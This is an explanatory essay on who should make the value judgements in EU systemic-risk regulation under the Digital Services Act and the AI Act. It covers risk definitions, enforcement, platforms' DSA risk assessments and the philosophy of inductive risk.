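# Who should make the value judgements in systemic-risk regulation of AI and online platforms

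## The two EU laws and the question of who decides

In European Union law, systemic risk is the risk that a very large online platform or a very capable AI model causes harm on the scale of a whole society. Two laws require companies to address it. The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in October 2022, governs online intermediaries, and its Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce such risks. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts a similar duty on companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Under both laws, the company assesses the risks itself, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the company.

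The interests at stake range from privacy and public health to "civic discourse" and, in the AI Act, society as a whole. Neither law ranks these interests or sets how much risk to each is tolerable. Someone has to make these judgements when applying the law, and legal scholars disagree about who it should be.

### Risk and systemic risk

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). The DSA does not define risk, but Article 34(1) of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires companies to consider the "severity and probability" of the risks they assess. A rare event with grave consequences can therefore matter as much as a frequent, mild one. Neither law gives a formula for combining probability and severity, or a unit for measuring the severity of harm to, say, an election.

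The DSA also leaves "systemic risk" undefined. Article 34(1) instead names four groups of risk that every assessment must include, which Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, summarises:

- the spread of illegal content through the service;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, in particular human dignity, privacy, data protection, freedom of expression and media pluralism, non-discrimination, children's rights and consumer protection;
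- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk, and a risk must meet every part of the definition. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain (the businesses that build products on the model).

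As written, the DSA lets a company identify systemic risks outside its four groups, while the AI Act's definition appears to be a complete list. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, doubts that this difference holds in practice, because harm to "society as a whole" can cover almost anything. The two laws differ more clearly on how harm spreads. A platform becomes systemic through its number of users, whereas a model can qualify on its capabilities even if it has few customers.

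### The cycle under the Digital Services Act

The DSA's cycle begins when the Commission designates the platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population (Article 33). Below, "very large platform" covers both. The designated companies include Meta, X, Google, TikTok, Temu, Booking.com and Zalando, and by Peers's count nearly half are not American. The duties start to apply to the company that runs the service, its "provider", four months after the Commission notifies it of the designation.

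The provider must then assess its systemic risks at least once a year, and again before it introduces any function likely to have a critical impact on them. The assessment covers the design of the service, its algorithms and how people use it, so the provider has to consider abuse by users as well as its own faults.

For mitigation, Article 35 calls for "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, such as changes to content moderation, advertising or the recommender system, the software that selects what each user sees. Providers must give particular consideration to how these measures affect fundamental rights. Palumbo points out that the text does not require providers to reduce every risk they find, and that they choose which risks to address, and how, under the Commission's supervision. Under Article 36, if a crisis seriously threatens public security or public health, the Commission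 may order providers to assess and limit their services' contribution to it.

Under Article 37, the provider must also pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year. The Commission may act on the audit or on its own suspicions. It can request information, open an investigation, issue preliminary findings and decide that the provider has broken the law. It can then order the provider to change its practices and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A provider can avoid the fine by offering commitments that the Commission then makes binding, an arrangement Peers likens to a settlement. A ban on a platform is very unlikely because it essentially requires the platform to refuse to remove illegal content, and a court must be involved.

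### The cycle under the AI Act

The AI Act's cycle starts from what a model can do. Under the classification rules on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, as they stood on 27 July 2026, a model belongs in the strictest class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also place a model in the class if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Reach can count in this decision, because the criteria cited in the Commission's questions and answers on such models include the number of users.

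*Article 55* then gives the provider four duties. It must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, release or use. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, and it must protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. The duty to assess and mitigate closely resembles DSA Articles 34 and 35, but unlike the DSA, Article 55 sets no yearly timetable and requires no audit.

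Providers may demonstrate compliance by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote in 2025, until a harmonised European standard replaces it. A provider that does not follow the Code has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. However, its entire evaluation unit had only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

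Parliament and the Council of ministers amended the AI Act in July 2026, weeks before the enforcement powers began. The amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as biometric identification. It did not change the definition of systemic risk or Articles 51 and 55.

One of its smaller changes affects who decides. Previously the Commission could approve a code of practice by implementing act, a formal measure on which a committee of national representatives votes. The amended Article 56(6) removes that option. The Commission now assesses for itself whether a code covers the legal duties, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where national governments have seats. It then publishes the result. The legislators said formal approval was not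 strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity.

### Where the laws overlap

The two regimes can no longer be told apart by saying that one covers platforms and the other covers models. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional DSA duties, and it also falls under the AI Act as a developer of general-purpose models.

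The designation rests on ChatGPT's web search, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say this is only part of the total, because many conversations involve no search. It is still unclear whether the DSA duties extend to ordinary chat. They see a case that the duties do, since Article 34 covers a service's "related systems" and the chat function could count as one. But they also note a precedent for partial coverage, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging.

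Recital 118 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, covers such cases. If a model is embedded in a designated platform and the provider meets its systemic-risk duties under the DSA, the corresponding AI Act duties are presumed fulfilled, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. It is hard to say how far this presumption will help OpenAI, because the same models also serve people who never use the search function and businesses that build their own products on them. A DSA assessment confined to search would miss much of that use.

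The Digital Omnibus brings the two regimes even closer. If an AI system is a very large platform or part of one, only the AI Office now supervises it under the AI Act, and the Office starts its examination from the assessment, mitigation and audit required by the DSA. The Office can still investigate and penalise breaches of the AI Act afterwards, but it may use information that officials obtained under the DSA only if the company agrees. For a service like ChatGPT, a single risk assessment by the company may therefore largely settle its duties under both laws, and the Commission checks that assessment under each.

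### The actors and to whom they answer

Providers make the first decision at nearly every step. They answer to their owners, to their customers and, through these laws, to the Commission. Voters can control them only through legislation. The DSA requires auditors to be independent of the provider, but the provider pays them and no elected body appoints them.

The Commission has the most public power here because it alone supervises and enforces the systemic-risk duties in both laws. It is accountable to voters indirectly. National governments propose its members, and the European Parliament elects its president and votes on the whole college of commissioners. Parliament can dismiss the college by a two-thirds majority of votes cast, but it cannot remove officials over a single decision about a platform. The Commission also issues guidelines. According to the European Commission's *General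 FAQ*, these are not binding, but they set out the interpretation it will use in enforcement.

Several bodies advise the Commission. One is the European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators known as Digital Services Coordinators. According to the Board's *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026), the coordinators share enforcement of the DSA as a whole with the Commission, but not the final say on systemic risk. The Board also publishes reports on recurring risks and ways to reduce them. *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, by the Polish member regulator UKE, describes the first of these as covering topics such as child abuse material, dangerous products and the addictiveness of social media. The coordinators must by law act independently of their governments, which protects them from political pressure but also weakens their link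 to voters.

Under the AI Act, the Artificial Intelligence Board consists of representatives of the member states, who answer to their national governments. The scientific panel's members are chosen for their expertise. An Advisory Forum brings in interested parties, and Uuk reports that in November 2026 its members elected one co-chair from a civil-society organisation and one from a company. All three bodies can advise, and the panel can also raise an alert about a model, but the Commission makes the decisions.

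Parliament and the Council are the democratic bodies in the strict sense, because citizens elect Parliament directly and the ministers in the Council answer to national parliaments. Together they wrote the lists of protected interests. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service, records that the two bodies also added the chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's original proposal. After adopting the laws, they can still amend them, as they did in 2026. Either body can also block a change to the 10^25 threshold by objecting within three months, or revoke the Commission's power to make such changes. But they have no vote on a designation, on the contents of the Code of Practice, or on whether a particular company has done enough.

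Courts get involved last, and only when someone sues. Governments appoint the judges of the Court of Justice, whose role depends on their independence, and only that court can interpret either law authoritatively. Companies have used the courts mostly to resist designation, with little success so far. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, rejected challenges by Zalando and Amazon, both of which have appealed. In October 2026 it also rejected one by the pornography site Stripchat. Peers notes that the case law has yet to clarify whether an individual can sue a platform for neglecting its DSA duties.

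### The question and the main answers

Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects and cites its sources, since this affects how visible news publishers are. Even if the assessment measures how many readers publishers lose, someone must still decide how much loss of media pluralism is too much, and whether users should accept less convenient answers to prevent it. These are value judgements, decisions about what matters and how much, and similar ones arise for public health, elections and the safety of children.

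Some argue that companies and expert regulators should make the value judgements in systemic-risk regulation, because they know the services, can revise their decisions quickly and work towards goals that the legislature has already set. Others regard these judgements as political choices, which in EU case law means choices that weigh conflicting interests and that only the legislature may make. On that view, Parliament and the Council should make them and answer for them at elections. Some proposals divide the work, with elected bodies setting priorities and limits, companies and regulators applying them, and citizens' assemblies advising on the hardest conflicts.

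## Where value judgements enter a risk assessment

A company that assesses a systemic risk makes at least six decisions. It defines the protected interest, chooses which harms to look for, chooses how to measure them, decides how much evidence it needs, decides what level of risk is acceptable, and picks a mitigation measure, which usually burdens some other interest. Neither law lists these decisions in quite this way, and in practice they overlap. Research can, at least in principle, answer the factual question in each decision, but it can only inform the value judgement that each also requires.

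### What the protected interest means

The DSA protects "civic discourse" without defining it. Researchers can find out how many people discuss politics on a social network, how often they meet opposing views and how many stop posting after abuse. But to decide whether any of this harms civic discourse, the company needs an idea of what good civic discourse is. A popular falsehood damages it if it mainly means accurate information, but if it mainly means open participation, removing the falsehood may do more damage than leaving it up. *Making sense of the Digital Services Act* (Loi, 2023), a study of platforms' risks to democracy, therefore begins with what is valuable in democracy, free speech and media pluralism before turning to cases.

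The AI Act's phrase "society as a whole" is even vaguer. If a general-purpose model lets companies hire fewer junior staff, economists can try to estimate how many jobs disappear. But whether that loss is damage to society or an ordinary effect of new technology depends on what one thinks a society owes its workers.

Legal interpretation narrows the choice somewhat. Palumbo finds a basis in EU constitutional law for every interest the two laws list, and suggests using the treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights to clarify what these interests mean. Public security and civic discourse are much less defined and more politically contested than fundamental rights, which are established legal concepts. He knows of no earlier EU law that made companies manage risks to values of this kind.

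Even assessing risks to rights requires a choice. Palumbo asks whether a systemic risk to fundamental rights means many violations of individuals' rights, or damage to the social conditions on which everyone's rights depend. If a platform's filters wrongly demote posts by journalists, the company would, on the individual reading, count the journalists whose freedom of expression it has restricted. On the structural reading, it must also find out whether reporters now avoid certain subjects and readers learn less about them, even if no reader could complain of a violation. Similarly, if an AI model slightly underrates job applicants from one ethnic group, a company assessing individual violations would count the unfair rejections. If it also assessed structural damage, it would consider whether most employers use the same model, since these applicants would then meet the same bias at most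 places they apply.

Palumbo traces the ambiguity to the word "systemic", which can describe a risk from a system, such as a platform, or a risk to a system, such as the flow of public information. He assumes that it covers both, because the recitals of the two laws refer to large-scale harm to systems that society needs. He also argues that the legislature would have had no reason to create a new category of risk if coming from a system were enough. But he leaves open whether the structural or the individual reading should guide the protection of rights, and thinks that legal texts alone cannot settle the question. The structural reading fits distributive justice, which concerns how a society shares out opportunities and risks, and it implies that companies owe a duty to the public. It would also require companies to judge what a healthy society looks like, which the individual reading mostly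 does not require.

### Which harms to look for and how to measure them

Whether a service could cause a particular harm, and how, is a factual question. But assessors cannot test for every possible harm, and choosing which ones deserve their limited time is a value judgement. The DSA requires platforms to assess four groups of risk, each of which is very broad. A platform that studies elections might look for false polling dates, abuse that drives women out of politics, or the decline of local news. According to *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, there is a strong consensus that disinformation is one of the main systemic risks. A platform that follows this consensus may have good reason to, but it will learn less about abuse and local news.

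The harms that an AI risk assessment finds often depend on whether it covers only the model or also the products built on it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reports the criticism that the AI Act defines systemic risk at the level of the model, while many harms appear only in those products. A developer that tests only its model may discover that it gives dangerous advice on pathogens, but is less likely to discover that a companionship app built on the model makes lonely people more isolated. Looking only for harms that appear in laboratory tests gives priority to harms that are easy to trace to the model.

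The next decision is how to measure the chosen harm. *Bridging Policy and Research Under the DSA*, by the research organisation ISD, gives the example of asymmetric amplification, where a platform's ranking system shows some political content more than other content "when compared to a neutral or alternative baseline". It is disputed whether the DSA covers the resulting risks. Even if it does, someone has to choose the baseline. Suppose a party receives 30% of all views of political posts on a platform, would receive 20% in a purely chronological feed, and won 35% of the vote at the last election. Its share of views is 50% higher than it would be in the chronological feed, but about 14% lower than its share of the vote. All three figures are factual, but the assessor has to make a value judgement about which comparison is fair.

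An AI developer that wants to measure how much its model helps with biological weapons could give the model a written virology exam, or it could test whether beginners do better at laboratory tasks when they have access to the model. Which test better predicts real danger is partly a scientific question. But if the exam tends to overstate the danger and the laboratory study to understate it, the developer also has to consider which mistake it would rather make. The AI Act's own measure is the amount of computation used in training, which has the advantage that engineers can count it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* cites scholars who worry that such thresholds, together with undefined capability benchmarks, leave it unclear which models qualify and could lead to uneven and politically influenced designations.

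A common set of measures would make assessments easier to compare, but Marsh and Loi (2025), in *A Dual Track Approach to Systemic Risks*, do not expect research to reach a clear consensus on topics such as "election interference" or "freedom of expression". They also warn that if regulators demand particular metrics, companies may optimise for those instead of for good outcomes. They would let companies use different methods, as long as each company can justify its choice against the alternatives that other researchers have recorded.

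### How much evidence is enough

Evidence never makes a claim about harm certain, so the assessor has to decide when it is strong enough. Philosophers of science call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk", a term from Carl Hempel. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the best-known argument that this decision involves value judgements. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has judged the evidence sufficient, though not conclusive, and how much evidence is sufficient depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison, but could be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

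Statistical conventions do not remove this judgement. Researchers often use a 5% significance level, which means that if there is no real effect, they will wrongly report one in about one of every twenty tests. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's statement that there is "nothing sacred" about such levels. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project scientists wanted to be, before detonating the first atomic bomb, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. He asks whether they ever put the question to themselves in those terms.

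The argument can be written as a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that a feature causes some harm. Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm, such as removing a useful feature for nothing, and M the cost of missing a real harm. Acting has the lower expected cost if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as:

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a real harm and raising a false alarm are equally bad, the company should act once the probability of harm exceeds 50%. If missing a real harm is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20%. Two people can therefore agree that there is a 30% chance that a platform's autoplay function damages teenagers' sleep, but disagree about whether the evidence is strong enough to justify changing the function.

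Rudner placed the value judgement at the end of research, when a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argues that it also arises earlier, when scientists choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Her examples come from studies of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. In a given experiment, a stricter significance level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects, and a looser one does the reverse. False alarms lead to excessive regulation, which costs industry money, while missed effects lead to weak regulation, which harms public health. A larger experiment would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

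Classifying the data was just as difficult. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a rat study that became central to dioxin regulation. Pathologists re-examined the same liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and each time they reached a different tumour count. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed on how to classify the slides, so they took a majority vote. Their result led Maine to relax its rules. Concealing which rats had received dioxin would not have fully solved the problem, because the livers of rats on the two higher doses were visibly damaged. Douglas concludes that the pathologists knew the possible consequences of a mistake in either direction and had to consider them in borderline cases.

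Platforms and AI developers face borderline cases too. People who label election falsehoods must decide whether to count exaggerations and half-truths, and people who grade a model's answers must decide whether a vague answer about a pathogen would help an attacker. If they count every doubtful case as harmful, the service will appear more dangerous than if they count none.

Douglas's third example is about interpretation. Some toxicologists assumed that dioxin is harmless below a certain dose, and others assumed that any dose carries some risk. The rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than rats given none, but there were only 50 animals at each dose, too few to detect a 1% increase in cancer. The data were therefore compatible with both views. Countries that assumed a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than those in countries that did not, such as the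 United States.

Small studies are an even greater problem for systemic risk, because small effects can harm many people. A harm that affects 1% of users would reach 450,000 people on the smallest platform that qualifies for designation. A developer might find that 50 beginners with access to its model do no better at a dangerous laboratory task than 50 without it. If the developer then reports that the model provides no help, it accepts the risk of having missed a small effect, which might matter a great deal once millions of people use the model.

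### What level of risk is acceptable

Once the company has an estimate, it has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough. Regulators in other fields sometimes set a numerical limit. Douglas mentions that US agencies treated a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as the limit for chemicals that damage DNA. No experiment could have produced that number, because scientists assumed that every dose of these chemicals carries some risk. The acceptable dose therefore depends on how much risk people are willing to take.

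The DSA and the AI Act do not say how much systemic risk is tolerable. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act uses systemic risk less as a concrete threshold for intervention than as a stand-in for what nobody yet knows about general-purpose models. Whoever applies the law therefore has to set the threshold. Suppose a video platform finds that its recommender shows content promoting eating disorders to one in 10,000 of its teenage users each month. Researchers can check the figure and estimate how many of these teenagers become ill as a result, but they cannot show that one in 10,000 is tolerable and one in 1,000 is not, because that is a value judgement.

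For AI, the difficulty is often that the harm is very unlikely but enormous. If experts put the chance that a model will contribute to an attack with 1,000 deaths at one in 10,000 per year, that is an average of 0.1 deaths a year, the same as from a fault that kills one person every ten years. Someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths would treat the two risks alike. Others would pay much more to prevent the attack, because a disaster on that scale also damages the institutions and communities that survivors depend on, or because they think society should be especially careful about catastrophes. The two laws do not settle this disagreement.

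### What other interests have to bear

Most mitigation measures protect one interest at the expense of another. An AI developer that wants to prevent misuse can make its model refuse more questions about biology, but the model will then also turn away more students, doctors and vaccine researchers. Tests can measure how often the model refuses legitimate questions and how often it answers dangerous ones, but deciding how many refused researchers are worth one prevented dangerous answer is a value judgement. Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, describes the values that the DSA protects as vaguely defined and contestable. Disputes over these values are easy to overlook when a company presents its choice as a technical setting.

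An invented example shows where the value judgement enters. A platform carries 10 million posts about an election, of which 100,000 (1%) are false. It can demote suspected falsehoods so that fewer people see them, and its engineers offer two settings. Setting A catches 90% of the falsehoods but wrongly demotes 5% of the other posts. Setting B catches 60% and wrongly demotes 0.5%.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
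|---|---|---|
| Falsehoods demoted | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| Falsehoods missed | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Other posts wrongly demoted | 495,000 | 49,500 |

Setting A catches 30,000 more falsehoods but wrongly demotes 445,500 more posts. Let w be how many times worse it is to miss a falsehood than to demote another post by mistake. Setting A is better only if 30,000w is greater than 445,500, so w must be more than 14.85. Only about 6% of the extra posts that setting A demotes are false, so a platform that chooses it must judge that catching one more falsehood justifies demoting roughly 15 harmless posts.

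The engineers could also recommend no demotion at all. Compared with that, setting B catches 60,000 falsehoods and wrongly demotes 49,500 posts, so it is worth using if w is above 0.825. Even if they agree on every figure in the table, someone who thinks a missed falsehood is five times as bad as a wrongly demoted post should choose B, and someone who thinks it is 20 times as bad should choose A.

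The choice between A and B depends partly on facts. If 2% of the posts were false instead of 1%, the break-even point would fall from 14.85 to 7.35, because each setting would catch twice as many falsehoods and make slightly fewer mistakes. If only 0.1% were false, it would rise to almost 150. The platform therefore has good reason to find out how common falsehoods are, but it can't determine the value of w from engineering facts.

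The example is also simpler than real life because it treats all falsehoods as equally bad. A false polling date could cause people to miss the vote, whereas a false story about a candidate's school days may change nothing. It also matters whether wrongly demoted posts are spread evenly or come mostly from supporters of one small party. A more realistic calculation would need several weights, and each would require a judgement.

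DSA Article 35 limits the choice by requiring mitigation measures to be proportionate. A setting that demoted half of all political posts to catch a few more falsehoods would be hard to defend under that requirement. But judging proportionality also involves comparing a benefit with a burden, so the requirement excludes extreme values of w without specifying which value to use. Palumbo points out that when a platform restricts lawful disinformation in this way, the justification for limiting users' freedom of expression comes almost entirely from the company's own risk-management decision.

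### Can experts leave the decision to others?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave others to decide what to do. His main reason is that people use the same hypothesis for different decisions. A batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus may be safe enough for a pet monkey but not for a child, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe cannot serve both the doctor and the vet. Applying the strictest standard to every use does not help, because it would be too strict for the monkey.

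This applies well to AI models. A developer might offer a model to a few trusted laboratories, sell access to the public, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. The same probability that the model could help someone make a weapon might be acceptable if only the trusted laboratories can use it and unacceptable if the weights are published. Jeffrey's proposal also suits the election example, where the engineers could hand over the table and the break-even point of 14.85, and somebody else could decide how bad a missed falsehood is.

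Under the two EU laws, however, there is often no separate decision-maker to receive the table. The company that estimates the risk also decides what to do about it, and the Commission reviews the result. *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (1998), Douglas's doctoral thesis, describes the traditional idea of risk regulation as consulting experts about the size of a risk, then negotiating whether and how to reduce it. If Jeffrey is right, the company's dual role is an argument for separating the two tasks more clearly, for instance by requiring companies to report their estimates apart from their conclusions, though the conclusions would still involve value judgements.

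Rudner had already answered a version of this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 30%, and must have judged the evidence for that figure sufficient. Jeffrey responded that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he admitted that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view. Douglas makes the more practical objection that decision-makers see the final estimate but usually not the many judgements behind it, such as how the pathologists classified the borderline slides. In the election example, someone had to label a sample of posts before the engineers could calculate that setting A catches 90% of falsehoods. Stricter labelling might have changed the 90%, the 5% and the 1%.

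Philosophers still disagree about whether Rudner's argument succeeds. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with some of the criticism but defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. If a company must rate each risk as low, medium or high, an expert whose estimate falls near the line between medium and high has to choose one, and it makes sense to consider the consequences of choosing wrongly. Another objection, associated with Isaac Levi, is that only decisions about how to act require ethical values, not decisions about what to believe. That distinction may exempt pure science from ethical judgements, but companies write systemic-risk assessments to decide how to act.

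A more serious problem for Jeffrey's proposal is that systemic risk often comes without credible probabilities. According to Palumbo, *Regulating the Undefined* (Loi et al., 2025) argues that there is no unified theory of systemic risk for society as an interconnected system. In the study of complex systems, a system is a set of connected parts that work as a unit, and a systemic risk is the risk that one part's failure will spread to the others. Systemic risk proved very difficult to define even in banking, where one bank's collapse can bring down the banks that lent to it. For civic discourse, it is not clear what the parts are, what it would mean for one of them to fail, or how the failure would spread. Palumbo adds that the Commission's guidance on the DSA does not clarify the concept and assumes that everyone understands it in the same way.

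People also make such systems harder to predict than natural ones. *Measuring, modeling, and managing systemic risk* warns against treating systemic risk as a merely technical problem that natural-science methods can solve, because people act on their own initiative and respond to one another. For example, if a platform demotes posts containing certain phrases, those who spread falsehoods will soon use different ones, and the error rates engineers measured beforehand will no longer hold.

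Without a theory, an expert can report how many people saw a falsehood, but any figure for the probability that it will damage democracy is closer to a personal opinion. Jeffrey knew that many statisticians thought there were often no reasonable grounds for assigning probabilities to hypotheses. One alternative is the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Jeffrey considered it far too pessimistic as a general rule. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right, but said there was no account of when. Decisions about powerful AI models face the same uncertainty. Whoever applies the law must make a further value judgement about whether to prepare for the worst case or the most likely one.

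Jeffrey's division of labour therefore works best late in an assessment, when people have agreed on what counts as harm and can measure it. It cannot help them decide what civic discourse means or which harms to assess, because someone has to define an outcome before anyone can estimate its probability.

### Which parts are technical

Much of a risk assessment is still technical. Once a company has defined what counts as an election falsehood, specialists can estimate how many falsehoods there are, how many people see them and how often a filter makes mistakes. They can also calculate the margin of error for these estimates, check whether a mitigation measure changed what users saw, and test whether people can get around a model's safeguards. Non-experts can ask for these answers and check how specialists obtained them, but voting on the answers would not make them more accurate.

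Technical findings sometimes settle the choice of setting. If the engineers found a setting C that caught 90% of falsehoods and wrongly demoted only 0.5% of other posts, it would be better than both A and B however people weighed the two mistakes, so they would not need to agree on w to choose among the three. Better tests and filters can therefore make some value conflicts less important, which is a good reason to give specialists the time and data to develop them.

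Values matter in deciding how much support for a hypothesis is enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Douglas agrees with Hempel that, once the background assumptions are fixed, whether evidence supports a hypothesis does not depend on what anyone wants, so a company's wish for its recommender to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is.

Douglas also says scientists need not consider these consequences when the chance of error is too small to matter in practice, or when a mistake would affect nothing outside the research itself, as with some work on beams of atoms. A count of a platform's monthly users can come close to meeting the first condition if the data are good. Findings about harm to elections or public health rarely meet either, since they are uncertain and companies and regulators act on them. Douglas treats useful research whose errors have hard-to-foresee consequences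 as a grey area, to be decided case by case. Early studies of how general-purpose AI affects society often fall into this area.

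## How platforms, auditors and the Commission decide under the Digital Services Act

In November 2024, 19 of the largest platforms and search engines published their first risk assessments and audits under the DSA. The companies had largely decided for themselves how to carry out the assessments. Hilary Ross of the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, investors, academics and civil-society groups, called this unusual in a discussion published as Jahangir's *Evaluating the First Systemic Risk and Audit Reports* (2025). She said that other industries that must assess risks typically have a set of methods and benchmarks. Under the DSA, some companies used internal methods, and others borrowed frameworks such as the UN's principles on business and human rights.

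The companies therefore made the first value judgements about systemic risk. The Commission has since taken over some of these judgements through guidelines, negotiations and fines.

### How companies score risks

The large social media companies follow roughly the same steps. They rate the severity and probability of each risk, combine the two into an "inherent risk", meaning the risk before any countermeasures, and then estimate the "residual risk" that remains after them. Beyond that their methods diverge, as Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, found when she examined the first two rounds of reports. Four companies described severity in 2024 as follows:

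| Company | What makes a harm severe | Levels of severity |
|---|---|---|
| Google | scope, whether anyone can remedy it | none given |
| Meta | scope, nature of the impact, who is affected | 5 |
| TikTok | scope, scale, nature of the impact, who is affected | 5 |
| X | scope, scale, whether anyone can remedy it | 5 |

These lists contain value judgements. Suppose a scam costs an adult €500, which the bank later refunds, and a campaign of mockery drives a 14-year-old off the platform for a month. The refund makes the scam less severe under X's factors, and the victim's age can make the mockery more severe under Meta's, so the two companies could rank these incidents differently.

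The scores can also be hard to interpret. In its 2024 report on Facebook, Meta put the inherent risk from child sexual abuse material in tier 5, from hate speech in tier 4 and from intellectual property infringement in tier 2. After mitigation, all three were in tier 2. Taken literally, these scores mean that Meta's controls removed most of the risk from abuse material and none of the risk from intellectual property infringement, and that the two now deserve equal concern. The tiers may be too coarse to show the difference. Watolla notes that Meta did not score probability and severity separately here, so outsiders can't tell whether abuse material has become rare or whether Meta considers the remaining material less harmful.

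Very few companies define systemic risk, and those that do stay close to the wording of the law. X reveals more in its definition, where it describes itself as one of many platforms that bad actors misuse, and many of the harms on its service as extensions of offline problems. Watolla objects that this shifts responsibility from the company to its worst users. This framing also affects the choice of remedy, since a company that blames bad actors will try to catch them, while one that blames its own ranking system will consider changing it.

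Meta added a category for deceptive behaviour, including fraud, to the four groups of risk in the DSA. But listing a risk does not settle how seriously to take it. On 3 December 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect its users from scam advertisements. Its investigation found that millions of these advertisements had appeared billions of times on screens in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*.

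### What TikTok's ratings leave out

A "rabbit hole" is a series of recommendations that draws a user into an ever narrower stream of similar videos. In its 2025 report, TikTok discussed this risk under the name "Concentrated Content" and accepted that repeated viewing can harm people even if every video complies with its rules. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok rated the risk. The company placed it in a broader category, "Online Engagement Risks", alongside extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the category as a whole medium-high for severity, "likely" for probability, medium-high for inherent risk and medium for residual risk. These ratings do not show how much the recommender system contributes to the problem, or whether the risk is greater for a 13-year-old than for an adult.

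TikTok's main countermeasure is software that avoids showing similar videos in a row. The company does not disclose how much repetition it tolerates, saying only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". TikTok decides internally how much risk is acceptable and can revise that decision at any time.

To support the medium residual rating, TikTok cites its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but the software deals with videos that break no rule. Isola points out that the number of removals doesn't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also measures its user controls by how many people adopt them, not by their effect.

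The ratings for fundamental rights are just as hard to check. TikTok rated the residual risk "Medium" in its third year of assessments, but ECNL (2026), a non-profit that works on civil-society law, found no substantive information about how the company reached that rating. Liberties and EPD, two European civil-society organisations, concluded in *DSA Risk Assessment* that companies had consolidated their approach in the second round of reports instead of learning from the first. Outsiders could still assess recommender systems less than any other part of a service.

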